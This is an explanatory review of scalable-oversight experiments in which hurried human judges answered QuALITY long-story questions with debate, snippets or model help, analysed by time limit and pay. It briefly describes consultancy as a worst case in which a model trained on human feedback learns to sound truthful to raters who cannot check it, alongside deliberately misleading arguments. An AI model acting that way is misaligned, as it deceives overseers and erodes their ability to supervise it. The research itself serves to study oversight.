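# How judges' time budgets affected debate and model assistance on long-story questions

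## The reading task, the forms of help and the time limits

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise a system on questions where it knows more than they do. Researchers can study this with ordinary people and texts by giving a person, called the judge, a question about a long story but not enough time to read it. Someone who has read the story, or a language model with the whole text in its input, then offers help. In 2022 and 2023, a connected group of researchers, most of them at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, ran several such experiments. In the experiments with time limits, judges had between one and five minutes. Does help from debaters or a model make up for having too little time to read the story, and does the answer depend on how much time the judge has?

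More time could make help either less or more useful. Judges with more time can find more of the answer on their own, which leaves less for the help to add. But they also need time to read an argument, and to compare it with the story if they want to do more than trust it, so judges with a very short limit may not be able to use good help. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on the stories and questions, so it is useful that the studies drew theirs from a common source.

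### The QuALITY dataset

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test language models on texts longer than most models of the time could process. The dataset has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about 381 English texts. Of these texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other non-fiction. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. They average 5,159 tokens, but that count includes punctuation marks, so the average is probably nearer 4,000 words. The fiction is longer than the articles, and a science fiction story is roughly 5,000 words.

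Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, and paid a bonus for every question that careful readers could answer and hurried readers could not. The wording of the questions reflects this incentive. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes one that asks what downside, apart from the expense, a night in the Jovian Chamber had for a character named Dennis. Two of the four options say that he missed a call-out to help capture a space pirate and differ only in what else happened to him, so someone who searches the story for the pirate still has to choose between them. In general, always picking the option that shares the most words with the text gets 26.6% of questions right, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

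Every question went through two checks. In the timed check, five crowdworkers read each question and its options for as long as they liked, without the story. They then pressed a button to see the story for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search it for keywords. When it disappeared, they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. They could submit early, and Pang and colleagues scored a blank as wrong. The workers answered 48.2% of questions correctly on average. They improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, which Pang and colleagues attributed to new search strategies.

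QuALITY-HARD is the half of the dataset, 3,360 questions, that most of the five timed workers got wrong. The label is rough because five people make a small sample, and a question that hurried readers get right half the time has an even chance of landing in the hard half. The timed workers in the last round were also more practised at searching than those in the first, so a question had to be harder to earn the label. Most importantly, the label reflects difficulty for someone with 45 seconds and four options, and a question may be much easier for a judge who has five minutes or only two options.

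In the untimed check, three to five workers read the whole text and answered all the questions on it, which took 50 to 60 minutes for twenty questions. The majority answer, counting the question writer's own, became the official one. Pang and colleagues removed questions that had no majority answer or that most workers found ambiguous or unanswerable, leaving 6,737 of 7,620. To measure how well people do with the whole text, they then gave 367 questions to fresh readers, three per question. The majority vote matched the official answer on 93.5% of the questions overall and 89.1% of those in QuALITY-HARD. One careful reader would probably score slightly lower than a majority of three, so comparing a single hurried judge with the 93.5% slightly overstates the gap.

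The untimed workers also rated how much of the text a reader needed to answer each question. For the hard questions, 81.3% of the ratings were for at least a long paragraph or two, but only 26.1% were for a third of the text or more. The workers agreed poorly with one another, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place in a story, which a helper could do for a judge.

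### Why researchers used a clock

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds with the story so that they could not simply read it and find the answer themselves. The researchers were interested in questions whose truth people cannot readily determine, such as those about dense technical text that calls for expert knowledge. They used long stories as a case they could study, because the answer is in the text but finding it takes longer than the judge has. Researchers might not know the right answer to a real expert question, but they can score every judgment on QuALITY because untimed readers have already settled the answers. The stories are also fiction, so judges cannot use general knowledge to work out, for example, what happened to Dennis in the Jovian Chamber.

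Parrish and colleagues concede that the time limit makes the task more artificial than they would like. It also handicaps people unequally, since fast readers and clever searchers get more out of 90 seconds than others do.

The alternative to a time limit is to hide the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed their judges only the arguments and the short quotations that went with them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) draws the same contrast between limiting judges' time with the story and not showing it to them at all. Under a time limit, judges can use extra seconds to check the story themselves as well as to read the help more carefully. If the story is hidden, they can't look up what comes before and after a quotation, however long they have.

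### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If this is true, judges can follow a single line of argument, chosen by two opponents who both have reason to attack weak points, and reach a sound verdict in far less time than a full inquiry would take.

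Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stops after the third statement chooses Alaska but would choose Bali after hearing the fourth. The length of a debate can therefore decide its outcome, and the timed studies used very short debates. In a single-turn debate, the judge sees one written argument for each of two answers, with no replies. A two-turn debate adds one counter-argument against each side. In both, people wrote the arguments and supported them with snippets, which are short passages quoted from the story. Irving and colleagues had described a similar approach for material too large to show to a judge, in which the debaters reveal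 small pieces that they cannot fake.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single advocate, the consultant, who has no opponent. The researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time. To do better, the judge must tell honest consultants from dishonest ones. Michael and colleagues used consultancy as the baseline for measuring what an opponent adds. They meant it to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's ratings. A model trained this way may learn to sound truthful to raters who cannot tell whether it is.

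Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is an experimental design in which debate or consultancy can serve as the help. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts only check the results at the end. On QuALITY, the time limit makes participants non-experts, and the official answers stand in for the experts. Bowman and colleagues used this design to study people who chatted with a language model for up to five minutes per question. Unlike a consultant, their model had not been told to defend a wrong answer, so its errors were ordinary mistakes.

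### How much of a story fits into the time

Bowman and colleagues estimate that a story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, or 167 to 333 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At 260 words a minute, 5,000 words take a little over 19 minutes, which is within Bowman and colleagues' range.

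In 90 seconds of uninterrupted reading at full speed, a judge who needs 30 minutes to read the whole story can read 5% of it, and one who needs 15 minutes can read 10%. If judges spend 15 of those seconds scrolling, hesitating and clicking, the range drops to about 4 to 8%. In five minutes at full speed, they can read 17 to 33%. The same calculation applies to the other time limits in these studies, including the 40 seconds with the story in QuALITY's timed check.

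| Time with the story | Share read, if the whole takes 30 minutes | Share read at 260 words a minute | Share read, if the whole takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 60 seconds | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 90 seconds | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 120 seconds | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 17% | 26% | 33% |

Most judges would skim, or search for a name and read around it, rather than spend 90 seconds reading a story from the beginning. The shares are therefore more useful as a measure of how much text a judge can examine properly after finding a promising passage. At Brysbaert's rate for fiction, a judge can read 390 words in 90 seconds, enough for a long paragraph or two if the judge goes straight to the right ones. In five minutes a judge can read 1,300 words, which leaves time to try a wrong passage first.

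The time limit covers reading the help as well as the story. If the arguments take 45 seconds to read, a judge with a 90-second limit has time left for 195 words of the story, and a judge with a five-minute limit has time for about 1,100. The judge with 90 seconds can therefore check very little of the arguments against the story.

### Time limits and time used

These figures are all time limits, meaning the longest a judge may take. The time used is how long the judge takes to submit an answer. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges had 90 seconds with the story and then, if they had not yet answered, another 30 seconds to choose an option. They could submit at any time, and the median time used was about 60 seconds.

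A time limit is binding when it stops judges who would otherwise have continued. A 90-second limit does not bind a judge who would submit after 60 seconds anyway, and raising it to 120 gives that judge time they don't need. A limit can bind some judges in a study and not others, and an on-screen countdown may hurry even those who never reach the end of it. Pay also matters. The judges in the single-turn study earned 15 cents per question and a bonus of 40 cents for a correct answer, so every extra minute on one question delayed the next payment. Bowman and colleagues' participants had less reason to rush because they earned at least 20 dollars per hour of active work.

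Researchers can also base a time limit on how long people take. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, first ran a pilot in which judges read the arguments or snippets without the story and with no time limit, then had up to five minutes with the story. Among the more accurate half of these judges, three quarters of the first judgments took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of the judgments with the story took at most 195 seconds. These figures add up to 296 seconds, so Parrish and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per judgment in the main experiment to give judges adequate time even on longer or more difficult questions.

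A limit chosen this way should seldom constrain judges. Judges in the two-turn study had a time limit more than three times as long as those in the single-turn study, but the difference in the time they used may have been much smaller.

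## Single-turn debate with a 90-second limit

In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues gave all judges the shorter of the two limits, 90 seconds. Some judges received only the story, others the story with snippets, and others the story with snippets and arguments. The researchers could therefore measure how much each kind of help added for judges in a hurry, but they could not tell from this comparison alone how much it would have added for judges with more time.

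### How the writers made their arguments

The stories and questions came from a draft version of QuALITY. Parrish and colleagues cut each question from four options to two, the correct one and a plausible wrong one. The wrong option had to have been picked by at least three of the five workers in the timed check, or named by more than half of the untimed readers when Pang and colleagues asked which rejected option was the best distractor. Parrish and colleagues dropped any question that had no such option. Judges had a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but could seldom dismiss the wrong option as absurd.

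They then hired 14 writers through the freelancing site Upwork, after giving the best of 112 applicants a paid trial. The writers read each story in full and argued for one of the two options on each question. An argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. Parrish and colleagues kept the texts short partly so judges could read them within the time limit.

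The researchers did not tell the writers which option was correct, although someone who had just read the story would usually know. They paid writers $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge who chose the writer's option. The bonus was 10 cents per judge if the option was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since a wrong answer is harder to defend. Five judges from a separate pool rated each question to determine the bonuses, so a writer could earn up to 50 cents for defending a correct option and $2.50 for a wrong one. This gave writers good reason to make their arguments for wrong options persuasive, as a dishonest debater would.

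One question in the paper asks what clearly showed the humbleness of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct option is that he did not realise people would treat him as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar. The wrong option is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

The argument for the correct option is that Si looks up to the Kudos Room as a place for the top of society and is taken aback when a woman there, Natalie, recognises him. In its snippets, Si recalls that he used to dream of such a place while in his spacecraft, and Natalie notices his space pin and is excited to be sitting next to him. The argument for the wrong option is that the people around Si expected a high standard of living and valued symbols of prestige, while he wanted only enough money for necessities. In its snippets, Si's standards differ from other people's, he prefers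 a modest retirement to more trips into space, and he would have liked something more tangible than a watch.

All six snippets are genuine, as a judge can confirm by checking them against the story, but that does not settle the question. The second argument's weakness is that none of its snippets shows Si behaving quaintly at the banquet. The argument makes a fair case that he had simple tastes, which a reader in a hurry could easily mistake for humility. An opponent might have pointed this out, but a single-turn debate doesn't allow replies.

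In the example, the two arguments come to about 160 words and the six snippets to about 200. At Brysbaert's reading speed of 260 words a minute, the snippets alone take about 45 seconds and everything together takes 83, which leaves 7 of the 90 seconds for the story. Most questions had slightly less to read, because arguments averaged 2.4 snippets each and these had three.

### What the judges saw

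Parrish and colleagues recruited 194 judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, judges had to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly on a test with short passages. Of the 400 applicants, 249 passed.

Judges could read the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting the clock. The story then appeared, along with any help the condition included. Clicking on a snippet scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it. When the 90 seconds ran out, the story and the help disappeared. If a judge still had not answered after the extra 30 seconds, Parrish and colleagues counted the question as wrong. They told judges after every task whether they had been right.

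Judges in the passage-only condition saw only the story. In the passage-and-snippets condition, they also saw the quotations that the writers had picked for each option. The third condition added arguments to the passage and snippets, which made it the full single-turn debate. Three judges answered each question in each condition. Over three rounds, the judges alternated between conditions in a random, balanced order, and no judge saw the same question twice. Some judges were much better than others, and the rotation kept the better ones from being concentrated in one condition.

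About one task in ten was a hidden attention check. In the conditions with help, Parrish and colleagues attached an argument or snippets from a different question to the wrong option, a mismatch that anyone who looked at the help should have noticed. Only 6.2% of judges did badly enough on these checks to lose access to the task. The median judge got 88.9% of the checks right, so 90 seconds was enough to spot help that had nothing to do with the question.

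### Accuracy with and without the help

Judges did best with the passage and snippets and worst with the passage alone, whether Parrish and colleagues counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two did. In about half of the questions, the wrong option had qualified by meeting both criteria, according to an appendix to the paper.

| Who had singled out the wrong option | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage with snippets and arguments |
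|---|---|---|---|
| Both timed workers and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed workers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

On the questions that met both criteria, snippets raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6. Whether differences of this size could be chance depends partly on the number of judgments. Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions. With three judges per question, that makes 4,416 judgments in each condition. If all were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 1 point. For the first row of the table, which has about half the questions, it would be about 1.4 points.

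The gain from snippets is nearly four standard errors, while the loss from arguments is only slightly more than one and could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each judge answered many questions and the writers argued some questions much better than others. Two other factors reduce the uncertainty. The same questions appeared in all three conditions, so differences in their difficulty largely cancel out, and the experiment included more questions than Parrish and colleagues could release, because some are in QuALITY's private test set.

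The arguments also lowered accuracy in the other two rows. If half of the questions belong to the first row, the overall loss compared with snippets alone is between 2.2 and 3.1 points, depending on how the rest divide between the other two. That is two to three times the simple standard error for the whole set, so the results suggest that the arguments did slight harm. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect, which is the safer reading because the same judges recur so often in the data. But a benefit of several points would be hard to reconcile with these results.

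No condition gave judges arguments without snippets, so the experiment tested whether written arguments add anything to quotations that a debater has already chosen in order to win. Those quotations are a large part of what a debate offers. Judges who had both arguments and snippets were 1.0 to 5.2 points more accurate than those who had the passage alone, and some of that gain could in principle have come from the arguments. In their later two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues treated the benefit of snippets as established and left out the passage-only condition.

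Snippets helped, but the judges were still far from reliable, achieving less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. Guessing gets half of these questions right, so we can correct for it by subtracting chance from the accuracy and dividing the result by one minus chance. A judge who guesses then scores 0% and a perfect judge 100%. On this scale, the first row of the table becomes 36% with the passage only, 47% with snippets, and 43% with snippets and arguments.

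Judges with only the passage were least accurate, at 62.5%, on questions whose wrong option had tempted untimed readers but not the timed workers. Parrish and colleagues had expected the reverse, because this condition closely resembled the timed check. They suggest that 50 more seconds with the story and two fewer options may have made the other questions much easier, but say they have no compelling explanation. Perhaps finding the right passage helps a judge reject an option that fools someone with 40 seconds, but helps less with one that tempts people who have read the whole story. The snippets count against this idea, because they helped judges find the right passage and raised accuracy most, by 9.8 points, on the questions where finding it should have mattered least.

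The arguments influenced judges' answers but did not make them more accurate. For every 10 additional words in an argument, judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its option, compared with how often judges who had only the passage chose it. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so a preference for longer arguments would have helped both. Each additional snippet increased that likelihood by 4.2 points when judges also saw the arguments and by 2.8 when they did not. Judges seem to have treated the amount of support as a sign of its quality, which is understandable given how little time they had to examine it.

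### How long the judges took

The median judgment took 69 seconds with the passage only, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Most judges submitted before the 90 seconds ran out. Judges with snippets were more accurate than those who had to search the story on their own, and their median time was 15 seconds shorter. Here, at least, help made up for some of the time judges lacked, probably because they didn't have to search for the right passage.

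The arguments added only 3 seconds to the median. Reading both arguments in the Si Pond example would take about 37 seconds at an ordinary pace, so many judges must have skimmed them or read them instead of the snippets or the story. A judge who submitted after 57 seconds had 33 seconds left, enough to read another 140 words, so the limit cannot have kept that judge from reading most of two arguments of this length.

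Judges may have stopped because they had seen all they needed. To look for a sign of this, Parrish and colleagues compared each judge's average time per task with their average accuracy. They found no correlation in any condition, apart from a very slight positive one when judges saw arguments, which was not statistically significant. This might suggest that extra time is worth little.

### Why slower judges are a poor guide to longer limits

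The comparison is between different judges, who differ in more than the time they take. Suppose that one judge is good at searching and gets 80% of questions right in 45 seconds on average, while another takes 75 seconds and gets 65% right. Each might gain five percentage points from another 30 seconds, but comparing the two would suggest that more time lowers accuracy. If the group also includes a few judges who are slow because they are careful, the correlation between time and accuracy across the group can be near zero even though every judge would benefit from more time.

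The judges differed in skill. Those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43, and Parrish and colleagues think some people were better at working out which words to search for. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* separates skill from caution in a task that took people about two seconds. Accuracy rose with both the amount of evidence a person waited for (caution) and the rate at which they gathered it (skill). A judge's average time reflects both, since waiting for more evidence lengthens it and gathering evidence faster shortens it.

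The correlation between response time and accuracy can have one sign across people and the opposite sign within each person. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) found this pattern when it reanalysed an experiment in which 11 people searched for a target on a screen in four long blocks of trials, although with so few people the correlation across them was not statistically significant. In educational testing, *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* reports studies in which faster work went with more correct answers, with fewer, or with neither. In one comparison, faster people did better on reading and worse on problem solving, and judging a question about a long story involves some of both.

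Following a single judge from question to question would remove the differences between people, but it would not solve the problem, because judges choose when to stop. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, analyse this with a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options. If the evidence favours the right option by δ per second on average and the noise has size α, the total after s seconds follows a normal distribution with mean δs and variance α²s. Someone whom the experimenter stops at s seconds picks whichever option is ahead, and is right with probability

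Φ(δ√s / α),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability rises with s. A person who is right 72% of the time after 60 seconds, for instance, would be right about 76% of the time after 90.

If the same person instead stops whenever the evidence for either option reaches a fixed level, quick and slow answers are equally likely to be right, because the person has the same amount of evidence each time. A plot of accuracy against time would be flat, even though more evidence would still improve the answers. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that it can be sensible to settle for less evidence as time goes on, since a long and inconclusive search suggests that the two options are hard to tell apart. In that case, slow answers are less accurate than quick ones.

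Their model describes simple choices between two items. Nobody has fitted it to people searching a 5,000-word story, where the evidence may arrive all at once when the judge finds the right paragraph, so the 76% figure is only an illustration. But the problem of people choosing when to stop does not depend on the model's details. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, likewise found that small changes in speed had inconsistent relationships with accuracy in real-world settings. Researchers have to change the time limit to learn how a longer one affects judges, and Parrish and colleagues did this in a small pilot. Even that works only if judges use the extra time, and the pay gave them little reason to.

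### What the pay rewarded

Parrish and colleagues paid judges 15 cents for finishing a task and another 40 cents for a correct answer, in order to discourage guessing. A judge who gets 72% of the questions right, which is about the accuracy in the first row of the table with snippets and arguments, earns 43.8 cents per task on average (15 + 0.72 × 40). At 60 seconds per task, that is $26.28 an hour.

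At 90 seconds per task, a judge completes 40 tasks an hour instead of 60 and must earn 65.7 cents on each to match the faster judge's hourly pay. Base pay is 15 cents and the bonus for a correct answer is 40 cents, so the judge would need to be right 127% of the time. Even with no mistakes, the judge would earn only $22 an hour, less than the faster judge, who gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

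This calculation assumes that the judge wants to earn as much as possible per hour, that another task is always waiting, and that no time passes between one timer stopping and the next starting. The last assumption matters least. If reading the question and moving on to the next task take 30 seconds in both cases, the accuracy needed falls to just under 109%, which is still impossible. These extra steps would have to take nearly a minute before even a judge with perfect accuracy could earn as much per hour at the slower pace.

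The supply of tasks matters more. A judge with a limited number of tasks should weigh the gain from an extra 30 seconds on each one against what they could earn elsewhere in that time. At $10 an hour, 30 seconds is worth about 8 cents, so the judge would break even only if their accuracy rose 21 points, from 72% to 93%. This is at least possible, but it is about five times the gain in the illustration above.

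Judges who cared only about maximising hourly pay would not read at all, since guessing once every ten seconds would earn $126 an hour. They would soon lose access, though, because judges were cut off if they got fewer than 60% of the attention checks right after doing at least five in a condition, and guessing gets only half of them right. Still, judges who took about a minute per question were clearly taking more care than they needed to keep their access. In a study of quick reactions, Hübner, Druey and colleagues (2021) also found that people lean towards accuracy even when this costs them money. *Of monkeys and men* discusses other studies in which many participants came close to the highest reward per unit of time, while some favoured accuracy, at least while they were new to the task.

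The pay makes an early stop hard to interpret, although it does not explain exactly when judges stopped. A judge who submits after 57 seconds may not need more time with the story, or may think that another half-minute is not worth a slightly better chance of earning 40 cents. To learn how much time judges need, researchers would have to pay them for their time or pay much more for correct answers.

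### What the judges made of the arguments

Parrish and colleagues also surveyed the 102 judges who had completed at least 10 tasks in every condition, and 91 replied. Those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in both conditions that had them. This may partly be because careful people are more likely to read snippets, but the result agrees with the comparison between conditions, where careful and careless judges were mixed. In the full debate condition, however, judges who said they read the arguments were about as accurate as those who said they ignored them.

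Of the 91 judges, 51 reported using the arguments. Another 21 mistrusted them and either ignored them from the start or stopped using them partway through because they found them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues could not classify the other 19 judges' answers. Mistrust was not associated with higher or lower accuracy.

The judges who ignored the arguments are unlikely to have hidden a benefit for those who used them. If a quarter of judges ignored the arguments and did as well as they would have with snippets alone, a 5-point gain among the others would still have appeared as an overall gain of nearly 4 points, but the table shows a loss in every row. Judges who skimmed the arguments are a bigger problem, because we can't tell from the survey how closely the 51 judges who said they used the arguments read them.

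Some mistrust is reasonable when half the arguments defend a wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues wonder whether a method that shows people misleading material from the outset is on the wrong track. But they also point out that language models already produce false and convincing explanations, which may do more harm when readers haven't been warned. They did not intend judges to ignore the arguments altogether.

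The researchers describe their result as a case study, say that it "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate, and think explanations will likely help people with some tasks. They suspect the main problem was that the two writers worked independently. Neither writer could point out what the other had left out, such as the banquet missing from the argument about Si Pond, so judges would have had to notice it themselves in about a minute.

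## The pilot that compared 60, 90 and 120 seconds

While writers were still producing arguments for the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tried out different time limits with the judges who determined the writers' bonuses. This pilot is the only part of the connected studies in which judges did the same task with different amounts of time, so it is the most direct evidence on whether the value of help depends on time. But testing that was not the pilot's main purpose, and its schedule makes the results hard to interpret.

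### The judges and the schedule

The pilot judges came from Mechanical Turk, like those in the main study, but had to pass a harder screening. They first read a 3,500-word text and answered 15 four-option questions about it, and 77 of the 140 people who finished scored above 85%. They then did a batch of timed judging tasks with extra attention checks. Of the 68 people who completed at least 24 of these tasks, Parrish and colleagues accepted the 57 who beat chance in at least two of the three conditions and failed at most one attention check. Of those 57, 55 took part and 42 worked in all three rounds. The share of people who qualified after finishing the first test was 41%, compared with 62% for the main study, so the pilot judges were probably better readers on average.

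Five judges answered each question in each condition. In the first round they all had 60 seconds. Several judges who saw arguments felt they had too little time to read them, so Parrish and colleagues raised the limit for half the questions in the second round, and raised it again in the third.

| Round | Limit for one half of the questions | Limit for the other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
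| Second | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Third | 90 seconds | 120 seconds |

### What happened when judges had longer

Parrish and colleagues chart how many of the five judges got each question right but give no percentages. In the appendix on the pilot, they write that moving from 60 to 90 seconds "resulted in only a very small accuracy increase". They add that longer limits helped most when judges had only the passage, and infer that reading time probably had little effect on accuracy when judges saw arguments.

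In the same paper's discussion, Parrish and colleagues write that limits between 60 and 120 seconds make "virtually no difference" and that judges tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. The two accounts are compatible, since accuracy could have risen slightly and then fallen slightly, but they suggest different things about the value of help. If the limit made no difference in any condition, the help was equally useful at all three limits, but if judges with only the passage gained most from extra time, the help was less useful when judges had longer.

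Suppose a longer limit raised accuracy from 66% to 69% with the passage only and from 71% to 72% with snippets and arguments. The advantage of having help would fall from 5 points to 3. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would make sense because judges without snippets have to search the story for the right place and could use another 30 seconds for another search, whereas judges with snippets already have several places to look.

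### Comparisons within a round and between rounds

The fairest comparisons are between the two halves of a round. In the second round, judges had 60 seconds for some questions and 90 for others, and in the third they had 90 or 120. The judges had the same amount of practice in both halves of a round, and the writers had received the same amount of feedback. The questions still differed, because each had only one time limit, and Parrish and colleagues do not report how they assigned the limits. No round included both 60 and 120 seconds, so a fair estimate of the difference between them would require adding the change from 60 to 90 in the second round to the change from 90 to 120 in the third.

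The chart groups the answers by time limit, not by round. If the rounds were equal in size, two thirds of the 60-second answers came from the first round, while half of the 90-second answers and all of the 120-second answers came from the third. Comparing time limits in the chart therefore also means comparing early rounds with late ones.

Practice alone could make the longer limits look better. In the main study, judges improved by about 4 points between their first 10 tasks and their last 10 in each condition, and most of the improvement came after the first 20 tasks. The pilot judges had practised during the qualifying stage but may still have been improving. At least 13 of the 55 judges missed one or more rounds. If the weaker judges tended to leave, average accuracy would have risen in the later rounds even if nobody improved.

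The writers were also learning between rounds, when they could see how many judges had chosen each of their arguments and how much they had earned. They could use this to improve their arguments for correct options, but they had more to gain from improving the misleading ones, because the bonus for persuading a judge of a wrong option was five times as large. Better misleading arguments would have lowered accuracy in the later rounds and hidden some of the benefit of a longer limit.

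This could explain why judges with only the passage gained most. Because they never saw the writers' work, more persuasive arguments could not offset any gains they made from practice and extra time. Practice alone is a less likely explanation, because it raised accuracy by similar amounts in all three conditions of the main study. A comparison within the second or third round would show whether the pattern held when the writers had the same experience, but Parrish and colleagues do not report one.

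Practice is unlikely to explain the small drop at 120 seconds, since it should have favoured the 120-second answers. The extra time may have had no effect, the questions in the 120-second half may have been harder, or the misleading arguments may have improved. The drop could also be due to chance.

### How large a difference the pilot could detect

The 1,472 questions in the released data allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If they were split evenly over the three rounds, each half of a round would have about 245 questions. With five judges per question, each condition would have about 1,225 judgments. If the judgments were independent and about 70% were correct, the difference in accuracy between two halves would have a standard error of 1.9 points.

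The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the five judges tend to get a hard question wrong, and each time limit was tested on different questions. If the chance of a correct answer varied by about 25 points from question to question, the standard error would be 2.7 points. The full pilot had more questions than the released data, which would reduce the standard error somewhat, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between 90 and 120 seconds could easily be due to chance.

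A real benefit might not be much larger than that. In the illustration with Fudenberg and colleagues' model, accuracy was 76% after 90 seconds. The same formula gives just under 80% after 120 seconds, so the extra 30 seconds add about 3 points, and only for judges who use all of them. If the 90-second limit had cut short a third of the judgments, raising it would have increased overall accuracy by only about 1 point, which was too small a difference for the pilot to detect.

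Parrish and colleagues do not report how long the pilot judges took. In the main study, most judges submitted before their 90 seconds ran out. Their pay rewarded quick answers, and the pay in the pilot was apparently the same. The judges who complained about the 60-second limit presumably wanted more time, but many of the others may have answered just as quickly when the limit was longer.

### How long the help takes to read

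The length limits allow a rough check of the judges' complaint. At full length, two arguments and an average of 4.8 snippets come to 2,200 characters (2 × 500 + 4.8 × 250). That is about 370 words at roughly five letters and a space per word, a figure that Brysbaert cites, or 400 if the words are slightly shorter. Writers may not have used all their space, but the estimate is close to the 360 words in the Si Pond example.

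Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute and non-fiction at 175 to 300, according to Brysbaert. Reading 370 words takes 69 seconds at 320 words a minute, and reading 400 words takes 137 seconds at 175 words a minute. The table shows how much time each limit leaves for the story if a judge first reads 370 words of help at one of three speeds in the fiction range.

| Time limit | At 200 words a minute | At 260 words a minute | At 320 words a minute |
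|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 170 words of help unread | 110 words of help unread | 50 words of help unread |
| 90 seconds | 70 words of help unread | 20 words of the story | 110 words of the story |
| 120 seconds | 30 words of the story | 150 words of the story | 270 words of the story |

The judges' complaint was therefore reasonable. In 60 seconds, even a reader near the top of the normal range could not have finished a full set of arguments and snippets. In 120 seconds, an average reader could have finished them and also read 150 words of the story, about 3% of a 5,000-word text.

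Brysbaert finds no evidence that readers can choose among different reading speeds, except that they can scan a text for particular words instead of reading it. Judges who are short of time are therefore likely to skip or scan part of the material. Skipping help may do little harm if one option is plainly wrong, but it's risky with an argument like the misleading one about Si Pond, which is weak because of what it leaves out.

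To check the quotations, judges need to see what surrounds them in the story. An average question has 4.8 snippets, so clicking through to each one and reading 50 words around it adds 240 words, which take about 55 seconds to read at 260 words a minute. With the 85 seconds for the help itself, the total is 140 seconds, not counting any time to compare the arguments or reread them. A judge with 120 seconds could check two or three snippets properly, but usually not all of them.

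### Whether two minutes was long enough

In an untimed pilot for their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues measured how long judges spent on the same kind of help. The more accurate half of the judges took a median of 73 seconds to make their first judgment, which they made without the story. Some of these judges saw only snippets, so those who also saw arguments probably took longer.

These judges later saw the story, after reading counter-arguments, and spent a median of 117 more seconds on it. The two medians add up to 190 seconds, excluding the time spent on the counter-arguments. This is only a rough guide to how long a full judgment takes, and these judges were freelancers with different pay and a slightly different task. But it suggests that careful judges who want to read the help and look at the story would often need more than two minutes.

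Parrish and colleagues write that 120 seconds may still be too short, in which case judges may have rushed as much as they did with 60. They doubt this because they would have expected the effect to vary more from judge to judge, and because accuracy was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

The first reason is sensible, since fast readers should benefit from a limit that is still too short for slow ones. At 320 words a minute, a judge with 120 seconds can read 270 words of the story after finishing the help, nine times as many as a judge who reads 200 words a minute. But the pilot had too few answers per judge to show such differences clearly. Under the same assumptions as before, each judge gave about 70 to 90 answers at each limit in the third round, across all three conditions, so the difference between a single judge's accuracy at 90 and at 120 seconds would have a standard error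 of 7 or 8 percentage points. The second reason depends on a small drop that could be due to chance.

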